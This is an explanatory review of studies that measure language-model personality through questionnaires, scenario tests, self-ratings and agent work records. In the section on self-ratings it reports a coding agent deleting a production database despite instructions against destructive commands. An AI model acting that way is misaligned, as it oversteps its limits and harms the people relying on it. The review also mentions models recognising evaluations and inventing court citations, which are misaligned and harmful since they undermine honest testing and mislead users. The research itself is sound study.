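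The researchers then used a different prompt, reversed the order of the options, or paraphrased the question, and measured how often the answers changed. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over eight models, and the percentage of open-ended questions the models refused to answer.

| Test | Prompt | Option order | Paraphrase | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 | 53.9 |
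| IPIP-NEO | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 | 49.5 |
| Anthropic's yes-or-no test, Big Five | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 41.7 |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 3.1 |
| Short Dark Triad | 54.7 | 66.5 | 27.3 | 45.7 |
| Anthropic's yes-or-no test, Dark Triad | 33.9 | 40.2 | 32.4 | 40.6 |
| TRAIT, Dark Triad | 28.1 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 3.3 |

TRAIT's clearest advantage is that models answer it. Their answers also depend much less on option order than they do in the ordinary questionnaires. Some of this difference may come from the number of options, because two random answers would differ 80 percent of the time on a five-point scale, compared with 50 percent on a yes-or-no question. Anthropic's test, which has no detailed scenarios, was about as stable as TRAIT for the Big Five, but TRAIT was more stable on all three measures for the Dark Triad. Paraphrasing changed Big Five answers about as often in TRAIT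 as in the ordinary questionnaires.

A third of the answers on TRAIT still changed when the options were reordered, but random changes largely average out over its roughly 1,000 items per trait. If 335 of 1,000 answers switched between high and low at random, the trait score would typically move by only 1.8 percentage points.

The large number of items also matters because a single scenario reveals little about how agreeable a model's answers generally are. For agreeableness, the models gave the same kind of answer in all five scenarios for only 11.7 percent of descriptions, and split three to two for 51.9 percent. If coin tosses had decided the answers, those figures would be about 6 and 62.5 percent.

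### A scenario answer as behavior

Chatbots ordinarily advise users, so a model's recommendation about the trip to Iceland is a sample of its behavior, even though the user is invented. Its answers are less representative of its behavior when it has to imagine acting itself. In one of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, six bags of groceries are on a kitchen counter, and the model has to say whether it would unpack and sort them or leave them as they are. The model only describes what it would do, so its answer is closer to a self-report about one specific situation.

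Liu and colleagues used four kinds of scenario: first-person choices, everyday advice, advice on how to handle a task, and tasks for the model to carry out. A model's profiles from the two kinds of advice correlated at .89 on average, but its profiles from first-person choices and from tasks correlated at only .63. Giving a model tasks is therefore a better way to learn how it will handle them than asking what it would choose in a scenario.

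Even realistic advice scenarios depend on unusual instructions. In early trials, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that most models often avoided choosing unless told to recommend one action. Their results therefore describe the advice a user gets after insisting on a clear answer. A user who doesn't insist may get a list of considerations on both sides, so two models with different scores could give nearly the same reply.

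A model may also recognize that it is taking a test. As an argument against questionnaires, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found that models often know when they are being evaluated. But Liu and colleagues' own scenarios ask the model to state "Choice: A" or "Choice: B", which is almost as recognizable. The scenarios in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* came with a notice that there were no right or wrong answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote messages that look like ordinary requests for advice, though the instructions after them could still reveal the test.

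Recognizing the test distorts a model's answers less when neither option is obviously better, as with forced choices between equally attractive statements. Researchers could measure the remaining effect by placing the same dilemmas in longer, ordinary conversations and checking whether the model's recommendations change.

### Self-rated characters and reported failures

Researchers can look at what models have done in actual use instead of inventing scenarios. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel. They compared the results with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on the same pairs. GPT-5.0's closest matches included the android Data from *Star Trek*, and Llama 4's included Benvolio, a minor character in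 *Romeo and Juliet*.

They also predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, based on how traits go together in the characters. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at .76 to .87 for the models they classed as closed-source in this analysis, and at −.03 to .49 for the open ones. Llama 4, for instance, rated itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous. Temperature settings may explain part of the difference. The paper gives the temperature as 1.0 for all models in one place and as 0 for the closed ones in another. If only the open models ran at the higher temperature, that would have made their ratings noisier.

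A high value means that the ratings fit together as they would for a believable character, but not that they are accurate. A model could get a high value by describing the character Data instead of itself.

Prama and colleagues used reported incidents as evidence of behavior. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable, but lawyers have submitted court filings citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Models also tended to describe themselves as careful, but in April 2026 a company founder reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted his production database despite instructions against destructive commands.

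These incidents are good reasons not to treat a model's description of itself as a guarantee. But the researchers didn't measure how often each of the 22 models fails, so they can't tell whether models that call themselves more careful cause fewer accidents. Nearly all the models claim to be knowledgeable, so that claim couldn't help anyone choose between them. The study's design therefore couldn't have produced evidence that the self-ratings contain usable information about behavior.

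### Traits derived from records of work

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* compares self-reports with measured behavior. The researchers collected 345,667 step-by-step records of agents doing tasks such as programming and research, and analyzed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They derived the traits from the records instead of looking for the Big Five.

An LLM labeled what the agent did at each step, and a word-counting program measured the agent's language. Together they produced 318 features, such as how often one kind of action followed another. The researchers adjusted these features for the task and for the software that ran the agent, then kept the 79 that were stable within tasks, fairly consistent across tasks, and different between models.

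Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six traits. Two describe how agents act (planful and deliberate) and four describe how they write (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

A feature could pass with an ICC of only .10, so most of its variation could be between records of the same model. A single record would then be an unreliable measure of the model, but the sample has about 350 records per model on average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of that many records would have a reliability of about .97. Random variation between records is therefore unlikely to hide a relation with self-reports.

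The six traits correlated with self-reported Big Five scores at an average of .11, ignoring the sign, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers call these correlations weak, but there may be no relation at all. Extraversion and the energetic trait correlated at .07 with a *p*-value of .58, which implies that roughly 65 models had both scores. With that many models, unrelated scores would correlate at an average of about .10 by chance, again ignoring the sign.

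The comparison has limits. The energetic trait is based on word use in work records, so it may have little to do with extraversion beyond the name. More planful models also succeeded at more tasks, so planfulness may partly measure ability. The records come from public benchmarks, which a model might recognize as tests, though they test its ability to do the work and give it no reason to present a particular personality.

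The self-reports thus had no detectable relation to how these agents worked. A weak relation is still possible, because 65 models are too few to reliably detect a correlation of .20, which requires about 194.
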